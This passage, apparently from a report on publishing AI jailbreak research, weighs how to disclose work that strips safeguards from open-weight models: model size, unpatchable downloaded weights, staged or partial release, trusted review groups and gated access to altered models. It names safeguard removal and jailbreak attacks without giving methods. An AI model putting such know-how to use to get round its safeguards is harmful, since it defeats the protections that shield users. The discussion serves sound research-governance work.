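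*Beyond the Binary* also points out that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models are about 400 times larger than others, and objects to judging them all under one label. Altered models also need to be distinguished by size, because posting a stripped model with 4 billion parameters adds much less to what people can do than posting a stripped Kimi K3 would.

It also matters whether anyone can repair the weakness. With ordinary software, researchers often tell the maker first and publish once there is a fix. This can work for a closed model, as when Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported attack on Fable 5. But developers cannot fix weights that people have already downloaded. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* treats this as a reason for more care, because the weakness remains open to anyone who reads about it. It also means that a researcher who waits for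 a fix before publishing will never publish. An early warning can help the developer only with its next model.

### Partial and staged release

Researchers can also publish only part of their work. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* suggests reporting overall results, broad types of attack, scoring methods and cleaned-up examples, rather than releasing everything by default. How much more to release would depend on how severe the weakness is, how widely it transfers and whether anyone can patch it.

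Summary results are enough to warn policymakers that safeguards are easy to remove, but not enough for other researchers to find mistakes. Much of the useful checking in this field has depended on more detailed results. For instance, Young traced Gemma's apparent increase in resistance to a single set of requests, which would not have been possible from an overall refusal rate alone.

Another proposal from the 2023 discussion was to circulate risky work among a small, trusted group before deciding whether to publish it. This suits a method that might defeat existing defences, because a few experts can judge its effect without spreading it. But trusted groups tend to be made up of people who already know one another. Young and Fafuła each worked alone and tested claims or side effects that larger groups had left unexamined, and it is not clear that either would have been included.

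The owner of an altered model or automated tool could let approved applicants download the files, or keep them on a server and let approved researchers submit requests. A server keeps the weights from spreading and leaves a record of use, but it rules out experiments that require changing the model. Downloads allow those experiments, but a single approved user can pass the files on. Both arrangements require someone to check applications for as long as the material remains sensitive, which a company can pay for more easily than a lone academic can.
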